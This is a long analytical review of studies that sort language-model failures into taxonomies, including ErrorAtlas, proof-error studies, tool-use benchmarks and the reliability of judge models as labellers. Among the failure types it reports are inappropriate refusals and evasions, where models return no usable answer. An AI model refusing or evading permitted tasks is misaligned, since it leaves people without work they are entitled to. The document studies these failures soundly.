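ErrorAtlas covers a much wider range of tasks with one list of 17 categories. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report its distribution for all 35 datasets and, separately, for three demanding benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH. The table shows some of the categories:

| Category | All 35 datasets | Three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.6% | 8% |
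| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% | 6% |
| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.1% | 35% |
| Computation Error | 8.5% | 22% |
| Output Formatting Error | 7.7% | Under 1% |
| Factual Error | 5.7% | 3% |
| Incomplete Reasoning | 5.0% | 3% |
| Answer Selection Error | 4.4% | 4% |
| Inappropriate Refusal | 1.4% | None listed |

The most common failure across all the datasets is omitting something the task requires, but on the three benchmarks it is faulty logic. The choice of datasets largely determines which failure looks typical. Fourteen of the 35 datasets test whether a model can call software tools correctly, and eight cover medical tasks. Errors in logic and computation would have ranked higher in a collection with more mathematics.

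The two columns may also describe different samples. The three benchmarks alone account for 947 logical reasoning errors, but 9.1% of the roughly 7,000 failures behind ErrorAtlas is only about 640. Unless the overall percentages are weighted, the second column must include failures from outside the main sample, possibly from a different mix of models.

Knowledge plays a much larger part in a study of Korean benchmarks, *KLEAR* (2026). *KLEAR* attributed 59% of 5,808 wrong answers to missing or wrongly recalled knowledge, and 30% to a failure to apply knowledge that the model had. Only one answer fit none of its 13 types. The contrast with the table's 3% for Factual Error reflects different definitions as well as different tasks, because a model can lack the knowledge it needs without stating anything false.

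In ErrorAtlas, Missing Required Element appeared in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, while Inappropriate Refusal appeared in 25 models and eight datasets. Small samples explain some of the absences. The study had about 85 failures per model on average, so if refusals made up 1.4% of every model's failures, about 30% of models would show none by chance. In fact, 70% showed none, which suggests that refusals were concentrated in certain models or tasks, although the number of failures per model varied.

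### Does each model have its own failure pattern?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models have distinct "failure signatures". They compared several models on a single benchmark suite. All of them often left out required content. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so most often but made the fewest formatting errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended more towards logical errors, and Mixtral 8x22B towards computation errors.

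The researchers also compared three models on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o had a higher share of reasoning errors than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made more factual errors. They tested the difference between the best and worst model in each of five categories, and it was statistically significant in four. Choosing the most extreme pair makes a significant result more likely, but all four results remain significant after correcting for the three possible pairs.

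These differences are therefore probably real on MMLU-Pro, but they may not carry over to other tasks. Even within MMLU-Pro, the mix of errors varied by subject, with health questions producing more factual errors than history questions. A model that fails more health questions could appear prone to factual errors for that reason alone. The researchers did not test whether each model's error pattern persists when the subject changes, as it should if the pattern is characteristic of the model.

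### Similar failures in mathematical proofs

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*. They gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems, ranging from middle-school to undergraduate mathematics. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each proof and marked which of ten kinds of error it contained. The models' accuracy ranged from 14% to 59.5%, but the researchers describe the models' failure distributions as "strikingly similar".

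Four categories dominated:

- Logic Violation: a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra.
- Hidden Assumption: the proof uses a theorem or operation without establishing that its conditions hold.
- Vague Argument: the proof relies on intuition or a word such as "obviously".
- Incomplete Proof: an essential part is missing.

These four also dominated at each of four difficulty levels. The shares of Logic Violation, Vague Argument and Incomplete Proof rose as the problems got harder, while the share of Hidden Assumption fell slightly. Guo, Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the distribution of failures has little to do with difficulty. Guan and colleagues' Countdown study also found the same patterns at every difficulty level, but in different proportions.

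This result does not contradict GRACE, because GRACE compared tasks that demand different skills, while all 200 problems here required a written proof. The proof categories are also broad. Almost any flawed proof contains a false, unjustified or missing step, so most failures would fit these four categories whatever their cause.

The judge may have made the models look more alike than they were. People who checked 240 proofs found the judge overly strict. It sometimes marked a proof as incomplete because the model had correctly used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. Such errors would add Incomplete Proof labels to every model's results. The checkers agreed closely with the judge, but they assessed only whether each proof was right or wrong, so their agreement does not validate the categories.

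Beesetty found a similar issue with word problems. The same category of failure was the most common in all twelve models, though their accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 70%. Beesetty attributes this consistency mostly to the classifier.

The main exceptions in the proof study were two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had much lower shares of Logic Violation and Vague Argument than the other models. They were also the most accurate, so they may have reasoned more rigorously. But one of them was the judge, and it may have been more likely to accept arguments in its own style.

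Which proofs counted as failures also depended on the judge. Gemini accepted 32.5% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 46.5%, and Doubao 1.6 accepted 63.5%. The tested models ranked in much the same order by accuracy under each judge, but their order for a particular kind of error could still change with the judge.

### How tools changed the dominant failure

The share of each failure type can change with the test conditions, even when the tasks and models stay the same. On the spatial benchmark, Vira and Harris ran the same tasks with and without a code interpreter and web search. They conclude that the dominant failure is Local-Only, their label for correct local logic with an inconsistent solution. Without tools, Local-Only was dominant for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro but not for GPT-5.2. Evasion made up 68% of GPT-5.2's failures, leaving at most 32% for Local-Only.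 Combining the models' totals gives more weight to Sonnet 4.5's pattern, because that model lost about 50% more points than either of the others.

Adding tools changed the three models in different ways:

| Model | Score | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% to 64.4% | Evasion fell from 68% to 44%; Local-Only rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9% to 38.1% | Local-Only fell from 68% to 44%; evasion tripled |
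| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.6% to 66.4% | Little change |

A fall in one type of failure's share does not show whether the model solved those problems or failed them in another way. If each point lost counts as one failure, GPT-5.2 had about 121 failures without tools and 101 with them. By this estimate, evasions fell from about 82 to 45 and all other failures rose from about 39 to 57, so GPT-5.2 evaded less with tools but submitted more wrong answers. Sonnet 4.5's Local-Only failures fell by nearly 50, but its total fell by only about nine, so other failures must have replaced most of them. These counts are approximate because about half the tasks allow partial credit.

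Gemini 3 Pro's stable mix of failure labels is misleading in a different way, because the model failed a substantially different set of problems with tools than without them. With tools, its score rose by 59 percentage points on Hyper-Snake, a planning task, and fell by 50 points on a task about enumerating topological arrangements.

The models' shares also differ partly because the models failed different tasks. Without tools, about a third of the points GPT-5.2 lost were on triangulation and covering a shape with tetrahedron shadows. Sonnet 4.5 lost 26 points on the pipe-loop task, where GPT-5.2 lost four. A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models failed.

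Tools may even have reversed the models' ranking on evasion. With tools, Sonnet 4.5's evasion share tripled to at most 56%, since Local-Only accounted for 44%. Its share without tools was therefore at most about 19%, far below GPT-5.2's 68%. If that share was 15% or more, Sonnet 4.5 ended up above GPT-5.2, whose share with tools was 44%.

Compressing a model can also change how it fails. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) found that three models began to fail at similar levels of compression but in different ways.

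### Newer models and easy questions

Most of these results come from models that have since been replaced. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

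This figure is not directly comparable with the shares in a failure taxonomy, because the researchers assigned the "visual perception" label before any model answered, based on the skill a question tests. If a model identified the mugs correctly but made an unrelated mistake, its answer would presumably still count under visual perception.

The selection of questions also affects the share. The researchers dropped any candidate question that all five models they tried answered correctly in all four attempts. If text questions were dropped at a higher rate than visual ones, visual questions would make up a larger part of the final test. The 73% is therefore good evidence about where errors remain on this test, but not about how often models misread images in ordinary use.

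Kelly and colleagues also found that a model's failures can change from one attempt to the next. Given four tries, the five best models could solve every family of related questions, but on average they answered consistently across repeated tries and close variants in only 85.8% of families. A failure study that collects one response per question may therefore find different failures if it is repeated.

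### Failure labels for models from late 2026

*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents handle incidents, sorted the failures of ten models into five named classes and "Other". The named classes covered at least 93% of each model's failures, but the largest class varied by model. It was "never declared" for three models, including GPT-6 Astra, "not lasting" for three others, "too early" for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and "off-list" for the remaining two.

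The same results show why ranking models by share can mislead. Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest share of "too early" failures, at 14.1%, compared with 26.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But Muse Spark 1.3 failed about 311 times and GPT-6 Astra about 126 times, so Muse Spark 1.3 had more "too early" failures, roughly 44 compared with 34.

Evasion varies even more in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests whether models can simulate an environment in text. For four Claude models, more than half of the failures contained no usable response. GPT-6 Astra's failures were mostly answers with a wrong value or a substituted data structure. A study's finding about how often current models refuse could therefore depend on which companies' models it included.

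The pattern of failures also changed between versions of the same model. Responses with no usable content made up 86.5% of Claude Fable 5's failures and 58.6% of Claude Fable 5.1's. As a share of all attempts, they fell from about 80% to 46%. Many of these responses were refusals, which may have been due to what was requested rather than difficulty with the task.

Two studies of agents had different results on whether weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones. *Blind Spots* (2026), which covers tasks in a computer terminal, found that repeated steps, disobeyed instructions and weak checking were among the most frequent failures for every model. Small models showed all three much more often than GLM-5.2, a larger model. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, wrong output was the most common failure for the stronger models, but the smallest models most often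 failed by reaching the step limit. Reaching the limit accounted for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures.

The labelling rules may explain much of the disagreement. The terminal study recorded every kind of failure that appeared in an attempt, so repeated steps and weak checking could both count. The multilingual study assigned each attempt one label, based largely on how it ended. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of steps cannot submit a wrong output, so an increase in one category reduces the other.

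### A model difference caused by the test setup

Some differences between models have causes outside the models. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) tested whether language models could detect money laundering in financial records. Qwen3.5-27B returned no response in 38.7% of cases, while two closely related models did so in 0.9%. In a failure taxonomy, those blank responses would make up 46% of Qwen3.5-27B's failures and could easily be mistaken for evasion.

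The researchers traced the blanks to requests that the service had rejected because of a mismatch in the allowed length. Qwen3.5-27B raised a false alarm in 63% of the cases it answered, similar to the 55% and 64% for the two related models. Without the request logs, a rater could not have told whether a blank came from a rejected request or from the model failing to answer.

### Testing whether rankings hold

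Few of these studies test rankings directly, but the existing evidence suggests that models' rankings may change between tasks. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 almost never refused Countdown puzzles but often gave up on *TopoBench*.

To test this directly, researchers would give the same models at least two tasks and have the same raters classify the failures using one list of categories. They would measure how often each category occurs as a share of all attempts rather than of failures. They would also need to repeat each run to learn how much the ranking of categories changes by chance.

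Such a test needs many failures per model. ErrorAtlas includes enough models and tasks, but it has only about 85 failures per model, an average of five in each of its 17 categories. If one model had five refusals and another had eight, chance could easily explain the difference.

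## Do different judges give the same failure the same label?

Beesetty tried to measure how often language models notice a required part of a problem and then drop or misapply it, and named this failure Compositional Collapse. It was the most common label for failures in all twelve models, mostly because of the labelling procedure.

Each model attempted up to 198 word problems. Beesetty excluded 60 attempts because the software had failed, leaving 2,316 records. These records cover only eight distinct problems, repeated with different numbers and in eleven languages, so the study has much less variety than a reader might expect from the number of records.

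### How the order of the tests set the result

For each wrong answer, the judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of Compositional Collapse and of two other categories:

- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that carries through the rest.
- Format Instability: the output breaks a required structure. This applied to only one of the eight problems.

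Failures with no evidence for any of the three went into a fourth category, Mismodeling.

A failure can be both Collapse and Drift, as in the tank response that ends at 85. It is Collapse because the model identified two separate daily losses and later misapplied them. It is also Drift because the early steps were right and a later one introduced the error.

Of the 775 failures with evidence for more than one category (50.1% of all failures), 761 fit both Collapse and Drift and no other category. The program that kept only the first match tested for Collapse first, so it labeled all 761 as Collapse.

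Mismodeling only collects what is left over, so the other three tests can run in six different orders. Beesetty tried all six on the same evidence:

| Category | Lowest share of failures | Highest share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning Drift | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Format Instability | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Mismodeling | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Collapse was the most common label in three of the six test orders, and Drift was the most common in the other three. Swapping only the order of the Collapse and Drift tests changed the most common label for eleven of the twelve models.

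The order of the tests also changes how the models compare. When the program tested Collapse first, Claude Sonnet 5 had the second-lowest share of Collapse, at 62.5%, and Neural-Chat-7b had the highest, at 90.2%. When it tested Drift first, Sonnet 5 had the highest share of Collapse, at 51.6%, and Neural-Chat-7b had at most 26.1%. Sonnet 5's share fell less because only 10.9% of its failures fit more than one category, compared with 72.3% for Neural-Chat-7b. But Sonnet 5 was labelling its own failures, and the study can't show whether they were less ambiguous or the judge treated them differently.

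Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the dominant failure and instead reported the share of failures that showed any evidence of Collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. The order of the tests doesn't affect this share, but mistakes by the judge about the evidence can.

### Agreement on the answer but not on the reason

Beesetty recruited one native speaker of each language to check the judge. Together they read 179 responses, along with the questions and reference answers, without seeing the judge's labels or the name of the category. They marked each final answer right or wrong, and for the 142 responses they marked wrong, they also recorded whether the response identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

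The native speakers and the judge almost always agreed about the answers, with a kappa of 0.932. They disagreed on only four, and all four cases involved incomplete text. Their labels for Collapse were very different:

| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not Collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

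They agreed on 72 of the 142 responses, or 50.7%. To correct for chance, suppose that each side had assigned its labels at random but used Collapse just as often. The judge chose it for 66.2% of the responses and the native speakers for 36.6%. Both would then choose Collapse for 24.2% of the responses and neither would for 21.4%, so they would agree 45.7% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore:

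κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

The judge's labels matched the native speakers' only slightly better than random labels would have.

Two other models labelled the same responses using the judge's original prompt. They also agreed closely with the judge about the answers and much less about Collapse:

| Rater compared with the judge | Kappa for the answer | Kappa for Collapse |
|---|---|---|
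| Native speakers | 0.932 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.917 | 0.348 |
| Qwen2.5-32b | 0.854 | 0.049 |

### The same judge with different instructions

These results could mean that Collapse is too vague to identify reliably, or that the judge applied it badly. To find out which, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language relabel the 142 wrong answers. The new reviewers marked 21 "Unclear". On the other 121, the two sets of human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither set had a kappa above 0.094 with the judge. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so vagueness could not explain most of the disagreement with the judge.

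Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received, word for word:

| Raters compared | Responses | Kappa for Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Original judge and second native speakers | 121 | 0.094 |
| Judge with human instructions and second native speakers | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with human instructions and first native speakers | 106 | 0.537 |
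| Judge with human instructions and original judge | 106 | 0.197 |

When the model was given the human annotators' instructions, its labels agreed with the second native speakers' labels almost as well as the first native speakers' had. Its new labels also agreed far better with people's labels than with its own earlier ones. This suggests that the fault lay largely with the earlier prompt rather than the model.

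Beesetty identified four differences between the original prompt and the human instructions:

- The original definition covered details that a model had "noticed or invented", while the human one covered only details it had noticed.
- The original prompt told the judge to look for evidence of every failure type in every response. People answered a single yes-or-no question, and only about wrong answers.
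- People saw a worked example, but the original judge did not.
- The original prompt told the judge to measure the response against the reference answer.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The model could also answer "Unclear" under the new instructions and did so for 26 of the 142 responses, which removed some difficult cases from the comparison.

The human agreement of 0.659 is also less secure than it looks. It falls to 0.467 if the "Unclear" answers count as Collapse. Everyone who used the human instructions also saw the same example, in which a model calculates a quantity and then leaves it out of the final step, so they may all have adopted the same narrow reading of the category.

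DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show the danger of using a second model as the only check. On the 121 responses, it agreed with the original judge at 0.333 but with the native speakers at no more than 0.090. Both models had the same prompt, so some of their agreement probably came from faults in that prompt.

### Faulty questions and reference answers

The original judge chose Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers did. Beesetty traced much of this excess to a translation error.

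One problem asks what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", 702 in all. Another 99 of the 900 puppies have spots, so the answer is 801/900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so only 99 puppies have spots and the correct answer is 11%, but the reference answer is still 89%.

All twelve models scored zero on this problem in both languages. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 responses reviewed by native speakers as Collapse. The first native speakers gave that label to 4 of the 32, and the second to 8. One native speaker noted, without being asked about the translation, that the model had treated the 702 puppies as unspotted because the text did not mention their spots.

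An automatic check had already compared the numbers across the translations and found other faults, including the apartment problem described earlier. It could not find this one because the missing words contained no number.

When Beesetty left out the puppy problem in every language, the judge's rate of Collapse labels fell from 1.81 to 1.17 times the native speakers' rate. The judge labelled 56.5% of the remaining 85 responses Collapse, and the native speakers labelled 48.2%. But kappa rose only to 0.180, which means they agreed on about 59% of the individual responses. They often disagreed despite their similar totals, and the same may be true in ErrorMap's comparison with human labels.

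Experts' reference answers can also be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected those errors, all of the disputed answers turned out to be right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. A failure analysis done before the corrections would have included more false failures than real ones. Two problems also left a convention unspecified, so Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one answer.

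False failures make up a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 20 with wrong reference answers, and two models answer all 20 correctly and are marked wrong. If one model makes 380 real mistakes on the other questions, it has 400 recorded failures, of which 5% are false. If the other makes only 20 real mistakes, it has 40 recorded failures, and half are false. Screening out questions, as Chu and colleagues did with a third of theirs, would matter even more in a study of the strongest current models.

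### Four checks before comparing failure rates

Beesetty recommends four checks for anyone who wants to compare failure categories across models:

- Change the order of the tests. If the most common label changes, report a figure that does not depend on the order.
- Report how many failures fit more than one category.
- Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
- If one rater uses a label much more often than another, look at the questions behind the difference before reporting it as a rate.

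The human sample has to include the hard cases, as this study shows. The reviewers for six languages finished first, and the models happened to do well in those languages. In this early sample, the judge and the native speakers used the label Collapse about equally often (62.1% and 58.6%), which hid the judge's overuse of it. Agreement was still low (kappa 0.280), which already suggested a problem.

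Vira and Harris's judge picked a single label directly, without going through a series of tests, so there is no test order to change. They could still ask the judge for every label that fits, which would show how much their five categories overlap.

Beesetty tested one newly invented category, one judge and eight school-level problems. Each language had only one reviewer per round, so differences between languages could be due to differences between reviewers. Beesetty also reviewed the Telugu responses in the first round. The human-reviewed sample was too small to test whether better labels would change the ranking of the models. The findings show that a labelling procedure can produce a misleading result, but other taxonomies need their own checks.

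### People agreed, but judge models did not

In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) studied how quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters less precisely, changes the model's reasoning. They collected 30,000 responses from five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, sorted the responses into six categories, two of them for correct answers.

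Two people labelled 300 responses and agreed on 279, with an overall kappa of 0.906. In a separate check, two judge models labelled 600 responses and agreed on 71.3%. The agreement was very different for individual categories:

| Category | Meaning | Kappa for two people | Agreement between two judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Right answer, complete reasoning | 0.852 | 90.3% of 227 |
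| Hollow Convergence | Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% of 73 |
| Shortcut Collapse | Required steps skipped | 1.000 | 80.6% of 155 |
| Premise Hijacking | False assumption accepted | 1.000 | 38.8% of 85 |
| Overcounting | Right value reached, then changed | 1.000 | 7.7% of 13 |
| Confidence Snowballing | Early error carried through | 1.000 | 0% of 36 |

The people disagreed only about whether the reasoning behind a right answer was complete, while the judge models disagreed mainly about why an answer was wrong. So a high kappa among people did not mean that judge models could apply the same categories. Oladri and colleagues also report no comparison between the human labels and the judge's, which revealed the problem in Beesetty's study.

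One of the paper's main results relies partly on the Confidence Snowballing label, which the other judge model did not confirm in any of the 36 cases. When the researchers compressed Llama 3.2-3B to 4 bits per parameter, Confidence Snowballing fell from 15.8% of its wrong answers to 0.2%, and Shortcut Collapse rose from 44% to 78%. They conclude that compression makes the model skip steps instead of carrying errors through a long chain.

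Oladri and colleagues acknowledge this and call the fall in Confidence Snowballing "suggestive". They consider the rise in Shortcut Collapse more reliable, with some justification, but the two changes are not independent because each wrong answer gets only one label. If a different judge had labelled all the Snowballing cases as Shortcut Collapse, Shortcut Collapse would have risen from about 60% to 78%, roughly half the increase they found.

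Two of the printed examples of failures also contain correct answers. In the Shortcut Collapse example, a car travels at 60 mph for 2.5 hours, and the model's answer of 150 miles is marked wrong. In the Confidence Snowballing example, Sam has 12 marbles and John has three times as many, and the model's total of 48 is marked wrong. The researchers may have made these mistakes when they shortened the examples for printing. If the same mistakes are in the data, some of the answers labeled as failures are correct.

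### Are observable categories more reliable?

Raters might agree more easily about something they can see in a record, such as a missing output, than about something they must infer, such as whether a model lost track of a detail. The evidence for this that looks strongest comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. They collected 931 recordings of AI agents using phone apps and asked judge models whether each agent had completed its task. They then classified mistakes that at least four of five judging methods had made.

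Two people sorted 30 of the judges' mistakes into seven categories and agreed on 29 (kappa = 0.957). The researchers attribute this agreement to defining the categories by "concrete, observable behaviors". One category covers judges that looked only at the final screen and missed a task completed earlier. Another covers judges that overlooked a condition, for example by accepting any parking lot when the task was to find the nearest one.

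Agreement was easier because the raters knew whether the agent had really succeeded, and therefore whether the judge had wrongly accepted a failure or wrongly rejected a success. This left them only three or four suitable categories to choose from. The sample was also small, with 29 agreements in 30, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of agreement runs from about 83% to 99%. The categories describe mistakes made by judges, so the result does not directly show how well people can classify mistakes in a reasoning trace.

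People agreed less often about whether the phone agents had succeeded, with pairs of annotators making the same judgment 88.4% of the time (a kappa of about 0.77). In Beesetty's study, the answer was a single number, and raters almost never disagreed about it. Whether an outcome is easier to label than its cause seems to depend on how clearly the task defines success.

*ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes in using software tools, allows a comparison within one study:

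| Category | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | 0.78 | 89% |
| Output-Fabrication | 0.60 | 84% |
| Result-Ignore | 0.53 | 86% |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | 0.23 | 95% |

The order roughly fits the idea. A rater can see from the record that an agent never called a tool, but has to judge what the agent needed before deciding that a call was unnecessary.

However, kappa is low for Unnecessary-Tool-Use partly because the label is rare. Suppose two raters each apply a label to 3 of 100 responses, but only one response gets it from both. They agree on 96 of the 100, but nearly all of that agreement is on responses that neither of them labelled, and kappa is only 0.31. Kappa values for common and rare categories are therefore hard to compare, even with the same raters.

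*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, may be a counterexample. Four experts judged whether the models' statements were grounded, and their agreement was only 0.398 on a version of kappa for several raters. Typical problems included incorrect counts and availability times that a model had stated without confirming. Raters should be able to check these against the record, but they still have to find the relevant statement and decide how much confirmation was enough.

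People can also agree about categories that require more interpretation. The native speakers reached 0.659 on Collapse, and Oladri and colleagues' annotators agreed perfectly on Confidence Snowballing, which requires tracing an error through several steps. Observable evidence seems to help people agree, but a precise question may help as much. The native speakers answered a yes-or-no question, with one short definition and an example to guide them.

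A fair test would have the same people label the same responses for both kinds of category, using equally detailed definitions and categories that occur about equally often. None of these studies does all of that.

### Reusing a taxonomy with a new judge

A reliability score depends on the annotators as well as the categories. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways teams of language models fail. They fall into three groups: problems with how the task is specified, poor coordination between the models, and inadequate checking of the result. The developers refined the categories through repeated rounds of human labelling and reached a kappa of 0.88. The annotators probably knew the definitions well by then, so new annotators might agree less.

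*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST to compare teams of small models before and after training. The researchers kept the original judge prompt and definitions but replaced the judge model with GPT-5-mini. After training, coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations, while specification failures stayed at about 88%.

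The judge could give a conversation several labels, so these rates avoid the problem with the order of tests. But the 0.88 does not apply to GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini was equally strict about conversations from before and after training, the improvement in coordination could still be real even if both rates are too high. But if training also changed the conversations' style in a way that affected the judge, some of the improvement could be false. Human labels for a sample from each group would help distinguish these possibilities.

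How a failure is defined can matter more than whether judges agree on it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system in which a judge model checked a team of models for false statements. If one model wrote that a teammate had given the wrong date, for example, the judge could count the wrong date as the writer's own false statement.

The researchers had three new judge models distinguish between claims a model asserted and claims it only reported from someone else. The new judges agreed well with one another about which claims were asserted, with a kappa of 0.763 over 10,992 items. Each new judge's agreement with the original judge was between 0.650 and 0.723 when any mention of a false claim counted, but between 0.355 and 0.414 when only assertions did. The original labels appeared to record which false claims a model asserted, but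 they were fairly reproducible only as a record of which ones it mentioned. The new judges' distinction still needs to be checked against human labels, which were pending.

Agreement can also depend on which models a researcher compares. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four judge models tried to identify the step where each of 47 failed attempts went wrong. One group of judges tended to choose early steps, while the other tended to choose late steps or report no mistake. Comparing two judges from the same group would make the labels look more reliable than comparing two from different groups.

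Some of this disagreement arose because individual judges were inconsistent. When the researchers ran each judge three times on 20 attempts, the GPT-6 models usually gave the same answer all three times, but GPT-5.5 and o3 usually did not. It is therefore useful to check whether a judge repeats its own labels before comparing them with anyone else's.

### Combining several judges

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of judge models could find faulty steps better than a single judge. Each judge read a mathematical solution and listed the steps it considered faulty, with an explanation and a severity rating. Then either the judges debated their findings under a moderator, or another model merged their lists. The main test used 200 solutions in which people had marked about 780 faulty steps.

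Claude Opus 4.6 working alone found 62.5% of the faulty steps, and about 82% of the steps it reported were really faulty. A group of five smaller open-weight models found 77.4% after debating, and about 78% of the steps it reported were faulty. Most of the benefit came from catching errors that a single judge had missed.

A majority vote found only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, depending on the group, because the judges rarely chose exactly the same ones. If one judge blames the step that introduces a false assumption and another blames the step that first uses it, neither step may get enough votes. Combining all the judges' lists gave most of the benefit of the debate, and did better than the debate for two of the six groups.

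Combining judges helped even when they were all the same model. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, followed by a debate, scored 82.3 on a measure that combines the share of faulty steps caught with the share of correct steps left unflagged. The best single run scored about 69, so one run evidently misses many errors that another can find.

These scores measure whether the group identified the faulty steps, not whether it explained the faults correctly. The researchers also sorted the faults into a taxonomy, but they did not validate it, and they warn that repeating the procedure could change the categories and counts. The group flagged an average of about one fault per solution even when the final answer was right, and these may be a mix of real faults and false alarms.

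A retry experiment gives some indirect evidence that the judges' explanations were useful. A group of judges flagged 877 of 1,920 solutions that the model Nemotron-3-Super had written to problems from the 2026 AIME, and the same model then tried these problems again. When it received only the locations of the suspected faults, it got 71.2% right, compared with 57.6% originally. When it also received the explanations and severity ratings, it got 76.2% right. Trying again may account for some of the improvement over the original attempts but not for the extra five points, so the explanations and ratings together must have contained some useful information, even if many individual diagnoses were wrong.
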